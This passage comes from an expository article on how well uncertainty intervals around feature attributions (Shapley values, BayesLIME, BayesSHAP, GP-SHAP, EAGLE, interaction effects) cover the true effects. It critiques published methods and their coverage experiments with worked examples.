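The data also constrain the conditional Shapley value much more tightly than the marginal one. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and each slope has a standard normal prior, the 95% interval for the farm gauge's marginal value is about 3.9 tonnes wide, and the interval for its conditional value is 0.39 tonnes wide. The harvests determine the sum of the two slopes well but provide little information about how that sum is split between the gauges, and only the marginal value depends heavily on the split.

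Researchers disagree about whether the conditional or the marginal Shapley value is the right one. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) take two identical binary features and a function that uses only the first. When both features equal 1, the conditional Shapley value of the unused feature is ¼, which they consider a flaw. They prefer the marginal value because it shows what happens when someone changes the model's inputs. Other researchers call it "interventional" for that reason, but intervening on a model's inputs doesn't make the score a causal effect in the world.

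Credit for unused features can be useful, though. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, where a lender's model may discriminate through a proxy such as neighbourhood. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application, and they tested both marginal and conditional values. In a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, and predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. They also used real measurements of 1,000 genes to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them, then fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. This shows that sharing credit can compensate for the lasso's arbitrary choices, but not that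 conditional values are causal. The neighbour's gauge would keep its 0.99 no matter how much data the agronomist collected.

The marginal version has a different weakness, since it needs the function's value at inputs that hardly ever occur. When the farm's gauge reads 2, the neighbour's almost always reads between 1.7 and 2.3, but the marginal calculation also needs the expected harvest when the neighbour's gauge reads 0, which is 14 standard deviations from its expected reading. A fitted model returns some number there, but the data-generating function may not, because, as Molnar and colleagues note, the expected outcome is undefined where the features never occur together. A flexible Bayesian model can still produce an interval, but its posterior in such regions depends mostly on the prior.

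Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, have to rule out such cases by assumption. They construct confidence intervals for the average size of a feature's marginal Shapley values under the data-generating function. Calculating this average from a fitted model would leave too much bias, so they add correction terms. The corrections require that the feature combinations created by the marginal calculation are not too rare in the data. For two jointly normal features, this condition fails once the correlation reaches 0.5.

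### Equally good models, different explanations

As in the example of the flat, models can divide the credit between correlated features differently and still predict equally well. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how often this changes the explanation an applicant would receive. On each of three credit and insurance datasets, they trained 100 networks that differed only in the random seed and computed Shapley values for 1,000 people. Two networks disagreed about a person's top three features, or the signs of their Shapley values, in 36% to 51% of cases, depending on the dataset.

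Contradictions in sign were rarer. In 9% of comparisons on the credit-card data, a top-five feature raised the predicted risk in one network and lowered it in the other. The figure was 55% for comparisons among the best 3% of 1,224 models with different architectures and settings. Two contradictory explanations can each be correct for its own model, but they can't both have the right sign for the data-generating function.

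This can happen even when predictions are confident. On two of the datasets, Brunet and colleagues found almost no correlation between a prediction's uncertainty and how well its explanations agreed. In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) retrained tree models on different subsets of census data and did find a link, with Shapley values varying over five times as much for people whose predictions were uncertain. They found no such increase with neural networks and SmoothGrad, a gradient-based attribution method. An interval for a prediction is therefore a poor substitute for an interval for its attributions.

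### From plausible models to plausible explanations

Marx and colleagues use the same multiplicity to construct intervals. The intervals are meant to contain the attribution of $f^*$, the model in the model class with the lowest expected loss on new data. If the class contains the data-generating function, $f^*$ is that function.

Their frequentist method collects every model that fits the training data nearly as well as the best one. Let $L(f)$ be a model's expected loss and $L_n(f)$ its average loss on the $n$ training examples. For sufficiently simple model classes, learning theory provides a margin $\epsilon_n$ such that, with probability at least 95%, the two losses differ by no more than $\epsilon_n$ for all models at once. In that case, for any model $f$,

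$$L_n(f^*) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon_n \le L(f) + \epsilon_n \le L_n(f) + 2\epsilon_n$$

The middle step holds because no model has a lower expected loss than $f^*$. The training loss of $f^*$ is therefore within $2\epsilon_n$ of the minimum, and the set of plausible models

$$\mathcal F_n = \big\{f : L_n(f) \le \min_{f'} L_n(f') + 2\epsilon_n\big\}$$

contains $f^*$ with probability at least 95%. Computing the attribution of every model in $\mathcal F_n$ gives a set of explanations, which contains the attribution of $f^*$ at least as often. This is coverage at each true function separately, with no prior. In practice nobody can go through every model, so the researchers search for the lowest and highest attributions by minimising weighted combinations of attribution and loss. If the search stops short of the extremes, the interval is too narrow and the guarantee is lost.

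The Bayesian method is the usual credible interval from posterior draws, with a small adjustment for the finite number of draws. Its 95% guarantee holds given the data, and therefore also on average over the prior, but only if the draws come from the exact posterior.

Marx and colleagues adapt conformal prediction for models such as neural networks, where exact draws are impractical. They draw a function from the prior, simulate outcomes from it at the real inputs, fit a model to them, and record the distance between the fitted model's attribution and the drawn function's. After many rounds, they use roughly the 95th percentile of these distances as the margin around the attribution of the model fitted to the real data. The guarantee holds only on average over the prior, so, as the researchers point out, an interval taken straight from the prior would also satisfy it.

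The experiment tested the methods on linear models with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. For each of 100 sets of true slopes drawn from the prior, it simulated 100 examples and computed 95% intervals for the Shapley values. It also included a naive interval, based on the spread of 100 refitted models, for comparison.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 0.25 |
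| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The naive intervals fail partly because refitting can repeat the same error. In an illustration where only the first of two correlated features had an effect, the refitted models consistently underestimated its importance. The frequentist intervals are about four times as wide as the Bayesian ones because the learning-theory margin must hold in the worst case. The Bayesian and conformal methods had an advantage because they were given the prior that generated the true slopes. With 300 intervals per method, sampling error is at least 1.3 percentage points, so coverage rates of 95% and 96% are indistinguishable.

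Interval widths also differ greatly between features, which the average doesn't show. The noise, priors and correlation are the same as in the rain gauge example, so a 95% interval for the slope of either correlated feature is about 2.0 wide, compared with 0.39 for the third feature.

Marx and colleagues then drew the true slopes from a distribution with mean 1, while the methods still assumed mean 0. Bayesian coverage fell to 75%, and conformal coverage rose to 99%. In the set-up they describe, the wrong prior mean should have left Bayesian coverage close to 95%. With 100 examples, it shifts the estimated slopes by about 0.01 or less. The slopes' posterior standard deviations are much larger, at 0.5 for the correlated features and 0.1 for the third. Something else in the experiment probably contributed to the fall.

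On real data, Marx and colleagues could measure only the width of the intervals, because the true attributions were unknown. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the conformal intervals for pixel attributions narrowed quickly as the training set grew from 10 to 1,000 images, and their width was negligible at 10,000. They also applied the method to eight tabular datasets. Weight, horsepower and engine displacement clearly mattered for a car's fuel consumption, but in a protein dataset the uncertainty was too great to say much about which features mattered more. These conclusions depend on priors over network weights, and Marx and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningful prior is hard to choose. They also caution that attributions of the data-generating function don't generally have causal implications.

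### Planted effects

Researchers who simulate the data choose the function that generates the outcomes, so they know its attributions exactly and can check whether intervals contain them. But they still don't know which features a model trained on those data has learned to use.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with a dataset of two images, one per class. Each image had one object in the centre and another near the edge, and the researchers intended both to count as relevant. The trained network classified both images correctly. It still did so when shown only the edge objects, but with only the central objects it did no better than chance. A heatmap that marked only the edge objects would be correct for this network, yet it would miss half of the planted features. With one image per class the example is extreme, and it doesn't show how often larger networks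 do the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand so that they knew which pixels it used.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained networks in the ordinary way and changed the data instead. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict them. Then they altered the images in one class, for example by adding a watermark. Apart from luck, a network could beat 50% accuracy only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95%, so those 70 must have relied on it. SHAP, the best of the five attribution methods, gave the altered region on average only 69% of the total attribution, when nearly all of it belonged there.

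An earlier dataset lacked this safeguard. It paired dogs and birds with distinctive backgrounds, on the assumption that a network would rely on the background alone. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on it could also classify the animals without the backgrounds. Their own procedure establishes which region matters but not the correct score for each pixel, so it cannot be used to measure the coverage of an interval for a pixel's attribution.

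Exact scores are available for models whose prediction is a sum of separate terms, each involving only a few features. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) used such models in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, where the value of each term is its true contribution to the prediction. They compared the value of a term involving two inseparable features with the explainer's combined score for both. The term values are exact for the fitted model, even if the terms do not resemble the process that produced the data.

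## What do the intervals around LIME and SHAP scores cover?

LIME and KernelSHAP can explain any model that returns a number for a given input. They change the input in many random ways, record the model's prediction each time, and fit a linear formula to the results. The coefficients of the formula are the attributions. Another set of random changes would give somewhat different coefficients, so *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, Bayesian versions that put a credible interval around each coefficient. The intervals' measured coverage was mostly good, but the values they are meant to cover do not depend on whether the model is accurate.

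### Attribution as regression

Write each query as a list $z$ of ones and zeros. A one means that a feature keeps its actual value, and a zero means that it takes a reference value. In images, the features are usually superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and a zero hides the patch. LIME and KernelSHAP choose the coefficients $\phi$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(z) - \phi^\top z\big]^2$$

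over $N$ queries. In LIME, the weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls with the distance between the query and the original input, at a rate that the analyst chooses. KernelSHAP uses

$$\pi_x(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features that keep their values. With these weights the regression returns exact Shapley values, provided that the explainer queries every combination of features and makes the scores add up to the total change in the prediction. With 20 superpixels there are more than a million combinations, so in practice explainers query a random sample.

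The coefficients can be right even when the linear formula fits badly. In the earlier example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and reference $(0, 0)$, the two scores must add up to 1, and the best fit gives each feature ½, its exact Shapley value. The formula predicts ½ when only one feature keeps its value, but the model returns 0. This misfit comes from the interaction effect, the part of the features' joint effect that their separate effects do not explain, and more queries cannot remove it.

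### From coefficients to intervals

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP treat the misfit as random noise:

$$f(z) = \phi^\top z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

For a given $\sigma^2$, each coefficient in $\phi$ has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The prior on $\sigma^2$ is a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution with parameters $n_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$. It works like $n_0$ imaginary queries with an average squared misfit of $\sigma_0^2$. BayesLIME sets both parameters to $10^{-6}$, so the real queries determine $\sigma^2$ almost entirely. The prior on $\phi$ has more influence because it pulls the scores towards zero. If each feature keeps its value in half of the queries and the average weight is ½, the differences between scores are about 7% too small with 100 queries and less than 0.1% too small with 10,000.

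Bayes' rule gives the posterior in closed form. Let the queries be the rows of a matrix $Z$, with their weights in a diagonal matrix $W$ and the model's predictions in a vector $y$. For a given $\sigma^2$,

$$\phi \mid \sigma^2, Z, y \sim \mathcal N(\hat\phi, \sigma^2 V), \qquad V = (Z^\top W Z + I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat\phi = V Z^\top W y$$

The posterior mean $\hat\phi$ equals the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP score if both use the same weights and the same slight pull towards zero. The posterior for $\sigma^2$ is centred near $s^2$, which is roughly the average weighted squared residual. To form an interval, the method repeatedly draws a value of $\sigma^2$ and then a value of $\phi$, and takes percentiles of the $\phi$ draws. None of this requires further queries to the model.

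When each feature keeps its value in half of the queries and $N$ is large, the variance of a score is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_j) \approx \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average weight. An interval can therefore be wide because there are too few queries or because the linear formula fits badly. With $s^2 = 0.01$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$ and 100 queries, the 95% interval extends 0.055 on either side of the score. With 10,000 queries it extends 0.0055, and doubling the typical misfit doubles the width. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the feature, so all the intervals in one explanation have nearly the same width.

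The intervals help an analyst decide when to stop querying the model. For one defendant in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting rearrest within two years, LIME gave contradictory scores with 100 and 2,000 queries. The BayesLIME intervals overlapped at 100 queries, so the ranking was still uncertain, but at 2,000 they clearly ranked the feature "Female" first. Slack and colleagues also solve the variance formula for $N$ to predict how many more queries are needed to reach a chosen width. For images of the digit 4, the predictions ranged from 200 to 20,000 queries, and the predicted widths matched the observed ones well. However, predicting an interval's width correctly does not show that the interval contains the right value.

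### The calibration test

To measure coverage, Slack and colleagues treated the scores computed from 10,000 queries as the true values. For each test input, they then computed 95% intervals from 100 queries and counted how many of the true values fell inside. They explained random forests trained on COMPAS and on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, as well as a small neural network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and the much larger VGG16 network for photographs (ImageNet).

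| Dataset | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet, corn | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet, broccoli | 91.4% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet, French bulldog | 94.8% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet, scuba diver | 92.4% | 94.6% |
| MNIST, digits 1 to 7 | 95.2% to 97.2% | 90.1% to 98.4% |

BayesLIME's coverage is close to 95% on most of these datasets. BayesSHAP's is more erratic, and on COMPAS its intervals miss more than twice as often as they should. (Slack and colleagues' discussion gives its lowest coverage as 89.2%, but their table has 87.9%.) The noise assumption may partly explain the misses. A fixed model returns the same output each time a query is repeated, so the misfit is not really noise. Its size can also depend on which features are present in ways that $\sigma^2/\pi_x(z)$ does not describe.

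The 10,000-query scores are accurate enough to serve as the reference. Their sampling error is about a tenth of the error at 100 queries, which would lower the measured coverage of a perfect 95% interval only to 94.9%. But each percentage in the table is an average over features and inputs, so it could hide poor coverage for the few superpixels with large scores.

Slack and colleagues also varied $n_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ between $10^{-5}$ and 100 for BayesLIME on images of the digit 4. Coverage was between 94.2% and 100% for 24 of the 25 combinations, and they concluded that the intervals are fairly robust to these choices. The exception, with $n_0 = 100$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 10^{-5}$, had 72.2% coverage. That prior is equivalent to 100 imaginary queries that the linear formula fitted almost perfectly. Combined with 100 real queries, it halves the estimate of $\sigma^2$ and makes the intervals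 29% narrower. The narrowing alone would lower coverage from 95% to about 83%, so something else probably contributed.

Nine combinations gave 100% coverage, which means that their 95% intervals were much too wide. With $n_0 = 100$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 1$, for example, the prior implies a typical misfit of 1, which is the full range of the model's output probabilities, from 0 to 1.

Another test used a function with known slopes. Slack and colleagues divided a plane into four quadrants, gave each its own linear formula, and took the slopes in the input's quadrant as the truth. BayesLIME's scores were closer to these slopes when its intervals were narrower, so a wide interval was a useful sign that a score might be less accurate. This doesn't test coverage, because halving the width of every interval would leave the relationship just as strong.

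The same function also shows the limits of adding queries. In its upper half, the slope in $x_1$ is 0.3 to the right of the vertical border and −0.8 to the left. For an input just to the right of the border, with queries spread evenly on both sides, the slope of the best-fitting line is the average of the two, −0.25. More queries narrow the interval around this value, which has the wrong sign, until the interval excludes the true slope of 0.3. Slack and colleagues prove more generally that as the number of queries grows, the uncertainty about the scores falls to zero, while the error term converges to the misfit of the linear formula. BayesLIME reports that misfit separately, so users have to look at both the interval and the misfit.

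The intervals therefore predict the scores that the same explainer would converge to if it queried the same model more times. That may be enough for auditing a model, but the intervals don't account for errors in the model itself. A COMPAS random forest trained on randomly shuffled labels would learn nothing about rearrest, yet its intervals could pass the calibration test just as well.

Coverage can fail even for this target. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) found no method with calibrated intervals for a word's effect when the model's probabilities were rounded to two decimals. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) proposes computing several independent sets of scores from small batches as queries accumulate, then building confidence intervals from the variation between them, which avoids treating misfit as noise. It suggests stopping when the largest standard deviation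 is, for example, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

### Uncertainty from the data

GP-SHAP, the method in *Explaining the Uncertain*, measures the uncertainty that BayesSHAP leaves out. It computes credible intervals for the Shapley values of a Gaussian process directly from their joint normal posterior. These intervals are for the attribution of the data-generating function, and they depend on how well the Gaussian process prior suits that function. GP-SHAP uses conditional Shapley values, so it also has to estimate the conditional distribution of the features from the data. It treats that estimate as exact, so errors in it do not widen the intervals.

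An experiment on house prices in 20,640 Californian districts compared the widths of GP-SHAP and BayesSHAP intervals but did not measure their coverage. It used a Gaussian process trained on either a quarter or all of the data, and explanations computed from either half or all of the feature combinations. BayesSHAP's intervals had the same width for all eight features, as the variance formula predicts, while GP-SHAP's widths differed between features. More data and more combinations generally narrowed both kinds of interval.

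Differences in interval width can be informative, but they can also distort a ranking. In a model that classified breast tumours as malignant or benign, the measurements "worst perimeter" and "worst fractal dimension" had similar average scores for one patient, but the score for fractal dimension was much more uncertain. Averaging the absolute values of the scores moved fractal dimension above another feature, "worst concave points", because the scores for fractal dimension varied more. Taking absolute values made an uncertain feature look important, as it did with the flag colour in the agronomist's trial.

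### Adding the two variances

BayesGP-SHAP, also from *Explaining the Uncertain*, combines the two methods. For a given $\sigma^2$, its variance is the sum of the variance from GP-SHAP and the variance from BayesSHAP. Chen and colleagues derive a similar split for any model and any explainer that makes random queries. Let $\theta$ be a function drawn from the posterior, and let $m(\theta)$ be the average score that the explainer would give it over many runs. The law of total variance then says

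$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(m(\theta)\big)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\phi \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{explainer}}$$

The model term measures how much the scores differ from function to function, and only more training data can reduce it. The explainer term is the average sampling error for a single function, which more queries reduce.

Return to the model with a fitted slope of 1.2 when the true slope is 1.0. Suppose the posterior for the slope has a standard deviation of 0.2, the same as the variation in fitted slopes between datasets. Each query still has a standard deviation of 0.6, so an explanation from 16 queries has a sampling error of $0.6/\sqrt{16} = 0.15$. The total variance is

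$$0.2^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625$$

which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.25. With 100 queries the total standard deviation is 0.209, and with 10,000 it is 0.200. Beyond 100 queries there is little left to gain, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the training data.

Coverage depends on how the analyst combines the two variances. The table gives the results for 16 queries when both the training data and the queries vary between repetitions.

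| How the analyst forms the 95% interval | Width | Contains the true slope |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the fitted model, include only explainer sampling error | 0.59 | 76% |
| Explain many posterior draws with the same 16 queries | 0.78 | 88% |
| Explain the fitted model, add both variances | 0.98 | 95% |
| Explain many posterior draws with new queries for each | 0.98 | 98.6% |

If all sampled networks share the same queries, and the queries produce the same error for each, that error shifts the whole interval without widening it. With new queries for each network, the errors average out at the interval's centre but make it wider than it needs to be. Chen and colleagues use new queries for each network in their LIME experiments, which measures the total variance but does not separate its parts. Running the explainer twice on each network would separate them, because the covariance between the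 two runs equals the part of the variance that comes from the model.

BayesGP-SHAP can also overstate the explainer term. The eight features of the housing data have only 256 combinations, and an explainer that has evaluated all of them has no sampling error. The BayesSHAP part of the variance is still above zero because it counts interaction effects as noise, as it would for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) avoids this problem for Gaussian processes with a particular additive structure by computing the distribution of the Shapley values exactly, so only the model term remains.

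### Choosing queries to narrow the intervals

If queries are expensive, an explainer can choose them instead of drawing them at random. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, use the same Bayesian regression as BayesLIME in a method called EAGLE. It starts with 10 random queries and then repeatedly selects the 10 best from a pool of 1,000 candidates, up to a total of 500. The best candidates have the largest values of

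$$\pi_x(z)\; z^\top V z$$

The factor $z^\top V z$ is large where the linear formula's prediction is uncertain under the current posterior, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for queries close to the input. Chugh and colleagues prove that the candidate with the largest product reduces the expected uncertainty about the coefficients the most.

EAGLE's explanations were more reproducible than BayesLIME's. Chugh and colleagues measured how much the top five features overlapped between repeated runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average overlap on six datasets ranged from 0.78 to 0.86 for EAGLE and from 0.62 to 0.77 for BayesLIME. EAGLE also needed 310 to 390 queries to shrink the posterior covariance $V$ as much as BayesLIME did with 500. Its 90% credible intervals were the narrowest in the comparison, which Chugh and colleagues present as an advantage, but they did not test the intervals' coverage.

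The shrinkage of $V$ is weak evidence about the quality of an explanation, because $V$ depends on the queries and their weights but not on the model's predictions. If the model returned random numbers, EAGLE would still choose the same queries from the same candidates and shrink $V$ by the same amount. Chugh and colleagues also found that strengthening the prior was enough to improve their measure of shrinkage.

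The width of the credible intervals depends on the predictions, through $s^2$, but narrow intervals can still be in the wrong place. Suppose a model has a single feature and $f(x) = x^3$, and we want to explain its prediction at $x = 0$, where the gradient is 0. Candidate queries are spaced evenly between −1 and 1 and weighted by $e^{-x^2}$. With random queries, LIME's score settles at about 0.53. EAGLE's rule favours points where $x^2 e^{-x^2}$ is largest, so after the initial random queries it chooses only points near −1 and 1. A line with slope 1 passes through both ends of the curve, so the misfit at these points is almost zero. Every run then gives a score close to 1, with a very narrow interval far from both 0 and 0.53.

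Chugh and colleagues prove a bound on the error of EAGLE's scores, but they assume the model is linear apart from random noise. Under that assumption, the choice of queries would not change the values the scores converge to.

Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) also choose queries to reduce posterior uncertainty, but they judge their method, *ShapleyOG*, by the error of its estimates. ShapleyOG fits a Gaussian process to the model's predictions for different combinations of features. It can represent interaction effects instead of treating them as noise, so its uncertainty about the Shapley values practically disappears once it has queried every combination. With a budget of a few thousand queries that each took at least a tenth of a second, its average error was lower than that of leading methods with fixed query schemes, given the same total computing time.

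## Why is coverage used to judge explanations when the true effects are unknown?

Coverage could be measured for BayesLIME and BayesSHAP by querying a model 10,000 times and treating the resulting scores as the truth. Nobody can query the data-generating function this way. A dataset contains inputs and noisy outcomes, but no record of how much of an outcome came from one feature or from two features acting together.

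Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, proposed using a model's predictions as a proxy for judging its estimated interaction effects. They wanted scientists to be able to use a neural network to find which pairs of features interact, such as a gene and a drug. A pair counts as interacting if the 95% credible interval for its interaction effect excludes zero, so intervals that are too narrow lead to false discoveries. Checking the estimated effects directly is, in their words, "almost impossible in practice, because of the lack of a ground truth", but researchers can check predictions against held-out data. Cui and colleagues therefore set out to prove that accurate predictions lead to accurate interaction effects (Property 1) and that calibrated predictions lead to calibrated intervals for those effects (Property 2). If both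 properties hold, researchers can improve the estimated effects and their intervals by improving the predictions.

Their standard for the intervals is frequentist coverage, which they treat as the "accuracy" of an uncertainty estimate.

### An interaction effect from four predictions

Suppose the agronomist also irrigates some of the plots. Compared with a plot that gets neither treatment, fertiliser alone adds 1.2 tonnes to the expected harvest, irrigation alone adds 0.8, and the two together add 2.5. The separate effects add up to 2.0 tonnes, so the interaction effect is 0.5 tonnes.

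For continuous features, the local counterpart is the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 g / \partial x_i \partial x_j$, an entry of the Hessian (the matrix of all second derivatives). It measures how quickly the slope in one feature changes as the other increases. If two features interact only through a product term $c\,x_i x_j$, this derivative equals $c$ everywhere. In a neural network it varies from input to input, so a global measure has to combine its values at many inputs.

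The second version of the paper does this with the Expected Integrated Hessian (EIH). It integrates the mixed derivative over a rectangle of values for the two features, then averages the result over the data. Let the rectangle run from $a_i$ to $b_i$ in one feature and from $a_j$ to $b_j$ in the other, while the remaining features keep their observed values. Integrating over $x_j$ gives the difference between two slopes, and integrating that over $x_i$ gives

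$$\int_{a_i}^{b_i}\!\!\int_{a_j}^{b_j} \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}\,dx_j\,dx_i = g(b_i, b_j) - g(b_i, a_j) - g(a_i, b_j) + g(a_i, a_j)$$

Only the predictions at the four corners remain. This is the same calculation as the agronomist's. The joint effect is $g(b_i, b_j) - g(a_i, a_j)$, and each separate effect is also a difference from $g(a_i, a_j)$. Subtracting the separate effects from the joint effect leaves the four terms above.

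The corner formula works for any model that returns predictions, even one without derivatives. For a differentiable network with many features, computing the Hessian directly takes less computation, because the number of backward passes grows with the number of features $D$, while the number of corner predictions grows with $D^2$. Cui and colleagues get an interval by repeating the calculation for many networks drawn from an approximate posterior. In their tests, 400 networks and 50 inputs were enough for a stable standard deviation.

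### From prediction error to effect error

Property 1 follows almost immediately from the corner formula. Let $f$ be the data-generating function and let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference between $g$ and $f$ at any corner. Each of the four predictions is off by at most $\epsilon$, so

$$\big|\mathrm{EIH}_g^{ij} - \mathrm{EIH}_f^{ij}\big| \le 4\epsilon$$

With $D$ features there are fewer than $D^2$ ordered pairs, so the errors over all pairs add up to less than $4D^2\epsilon$. Counting six predictions per pair, before any cancel, gives $6D^2\epsilon$, with the same constant as the proof in the paper's appendix.

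The inequality is correct, but a test set measures the average error at inputs that occur in the data, not $\epsilon$. The corners are combinations of values that may never occur. In their proof, Cui and colleagues average the error over the data and then call it the maximum.

The rain gauges show how much this can matter. The two readings have a correlation of 0.99, and the expected harvest is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so there is no interaction. As an illustration, suppose the fitted model is

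$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

The readings typically differ by about 0.14, so the extra term averages 0.01 on real records and the model looks excellent. On the rectangle where both readings run from 0 to 2, the extra term is 2 at the corners $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and the estimated interaction effect is $2 - 4 - 2 + 0 = -4$. Property 1 still holds, because an $\epsilon$ of 2 allows an error of up to 8. But using the average test error as $\epsilon$ would give a bound of only 0.04.

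Marginal Shapley values have the same weakness, and *LUCID* criticizes any attribution method that replaces a feature's value without considering the other features on the same grounds.

### Averaging the Hessian in groups

In the version published in 2020, Cui and colleagues use the Group Expected Hessian (GEH) instead, which evaluates the mixed derivative at observed inputs and needs no corners. They sort the inputs into $M$ clusters $A_1, \dots, A_M$, average the derivative within each cluster, take the absolute value, and average over the clusters in proportion to their size:

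$$\text{M-GEH}_g^{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|A_m|}{\sum_k |A_k|}\,\left|\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial^2 g(x)}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}\,\Big|\, x \in A_m\right]\right|$$

The number of clusters, $M$, determines how much the mixed derivatives cancel when averaged. For example, if $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$ and $x_1$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mixed derivative, $2x_1$, averages zero over all the data, so with one cluster the measured interaction is zero. With two clusters, split at $x_1 = 0$, the averages are −1 and 1 and the GEH is 1. If every input is its own cluster, nothing cancels, and random fluctuations in a fitted network count as interactions. Cui and colleagues increase $M$ until the ranking of the interactions stabilizes.

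They state Property 1 for the GEH too, on the assumption that $f$ and $g$ are Lipschitz functions, meaning that there is a limit to how steep they can be. That assumption does not stop derivatives from going wrong. Consider a single feature and suppose that

$$g(x) = f(x) + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

The prediction error never exceeds 0.01, but the gradient error is $10\cos(1000x)$, which reaches 10. Replacing the error term with $0.0001\sin(100{,}000x)$ makes the predictions a hundred times more accurate but leaves the maximum gradient error at 10. Both error terms satisfy the Lipschitz condition because neither is ever steeper than 10. The errors in the second derivative are larger, reaching 10,000 in the first case and a million in the second.

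Averaging the derivatives restores some protection against large errors. If the data fill a rectangle evenly, the average mixed derivative is the four-corner combination divided by the rectangle's area, so its error is at most $4\epsilon$ divided by that area. Splitting the rectangle into $M$ equal parts multiplies this limit by $M$. Using more clusters therefore reveals more interactions, but a small prediction error then guarantees less about the accuracy of each average, and with one input per cluster it guarantees nothing. Averaging also offers less protection when the data lie along a narrow diagonal, as in the rain gauge example. There, the mixed derivative of the extra term is −1 at every input, so the GEH is 1 when it should be 0, however many clusters there are.

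Smoothness also limits the gradient error. If the second derivative of the prediction error never exceeds $B$ in size, a classical inequality keeps the gradient error within $\sqrt{2B\epsilon}$, which is 0.14 when $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. For the same $B$, making this limit ten times smaller requires predictions a hundred times more accurate. Calculating the limit also requires a value for $B$, which a test set does not provide.

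The absolute values cause problems for the intervals, as they did with the flag colour in the agronomist's trial. Cui and colleagues report the mean of the GEH over the posterior draws plus or minus two standard deviations. They justify this by arguing that the GEH is approximately normal when the number of draws is large. More draws make the estimated mean and standard deviation more precise, but they don't change the shape of the distribution. Suppose there is no interaction and the posterior for each cluster's average derivative is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With one cluster, the interval for the GEH runs from −0.41 to 2.00 and correctly includes zero. With three equal clusters whose errors are independent, it runs from 0.10 to 1.49 and wrongly excludes zero. Errors in neighbouring clusters are usually correlated, which makes the effect milder, but the problem is consistent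 with the many false positives that Cui and colleagues found when every input was its own cluster.

### From calibrated predictions to calibrated effects

According to Property 2, researchers can make the intervals for interaction effects as well calibrated as they like by improving the calibration of the predictions. The appendix to the second version proves this for sums of predictions and extends it to any linear combination, including the four corners of the EIH.

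At input $i$, let the model's distribution have mean $\hat\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$, and let the correct distribution have mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The proof compares the interval $\hat\mu_i \pm \alpha\hat\sigma_i$ with $\mu_i \pm \alpha\sigma_i$. Its measure of calibration amounts to the length of their overlap divided by the total length they span. If the intervals partly overlap and their centres are $\Delta_i$ apart, this is

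$$\delta_i(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha s_i - \Delta_i}{\alpha s_i + \Delta_i} = 1 - \frac{2\Delta_i}{\alpha s_i + \Delta_i}, \qquad s_i = \sigma_i + \hat\sigma_i$$

A score of 1 means that the intervals coincide. (If one lies inside the other, the formula no longer gives the overlap. For two intervals with the same centre it returns 1 even if the model's is far too narrow.)

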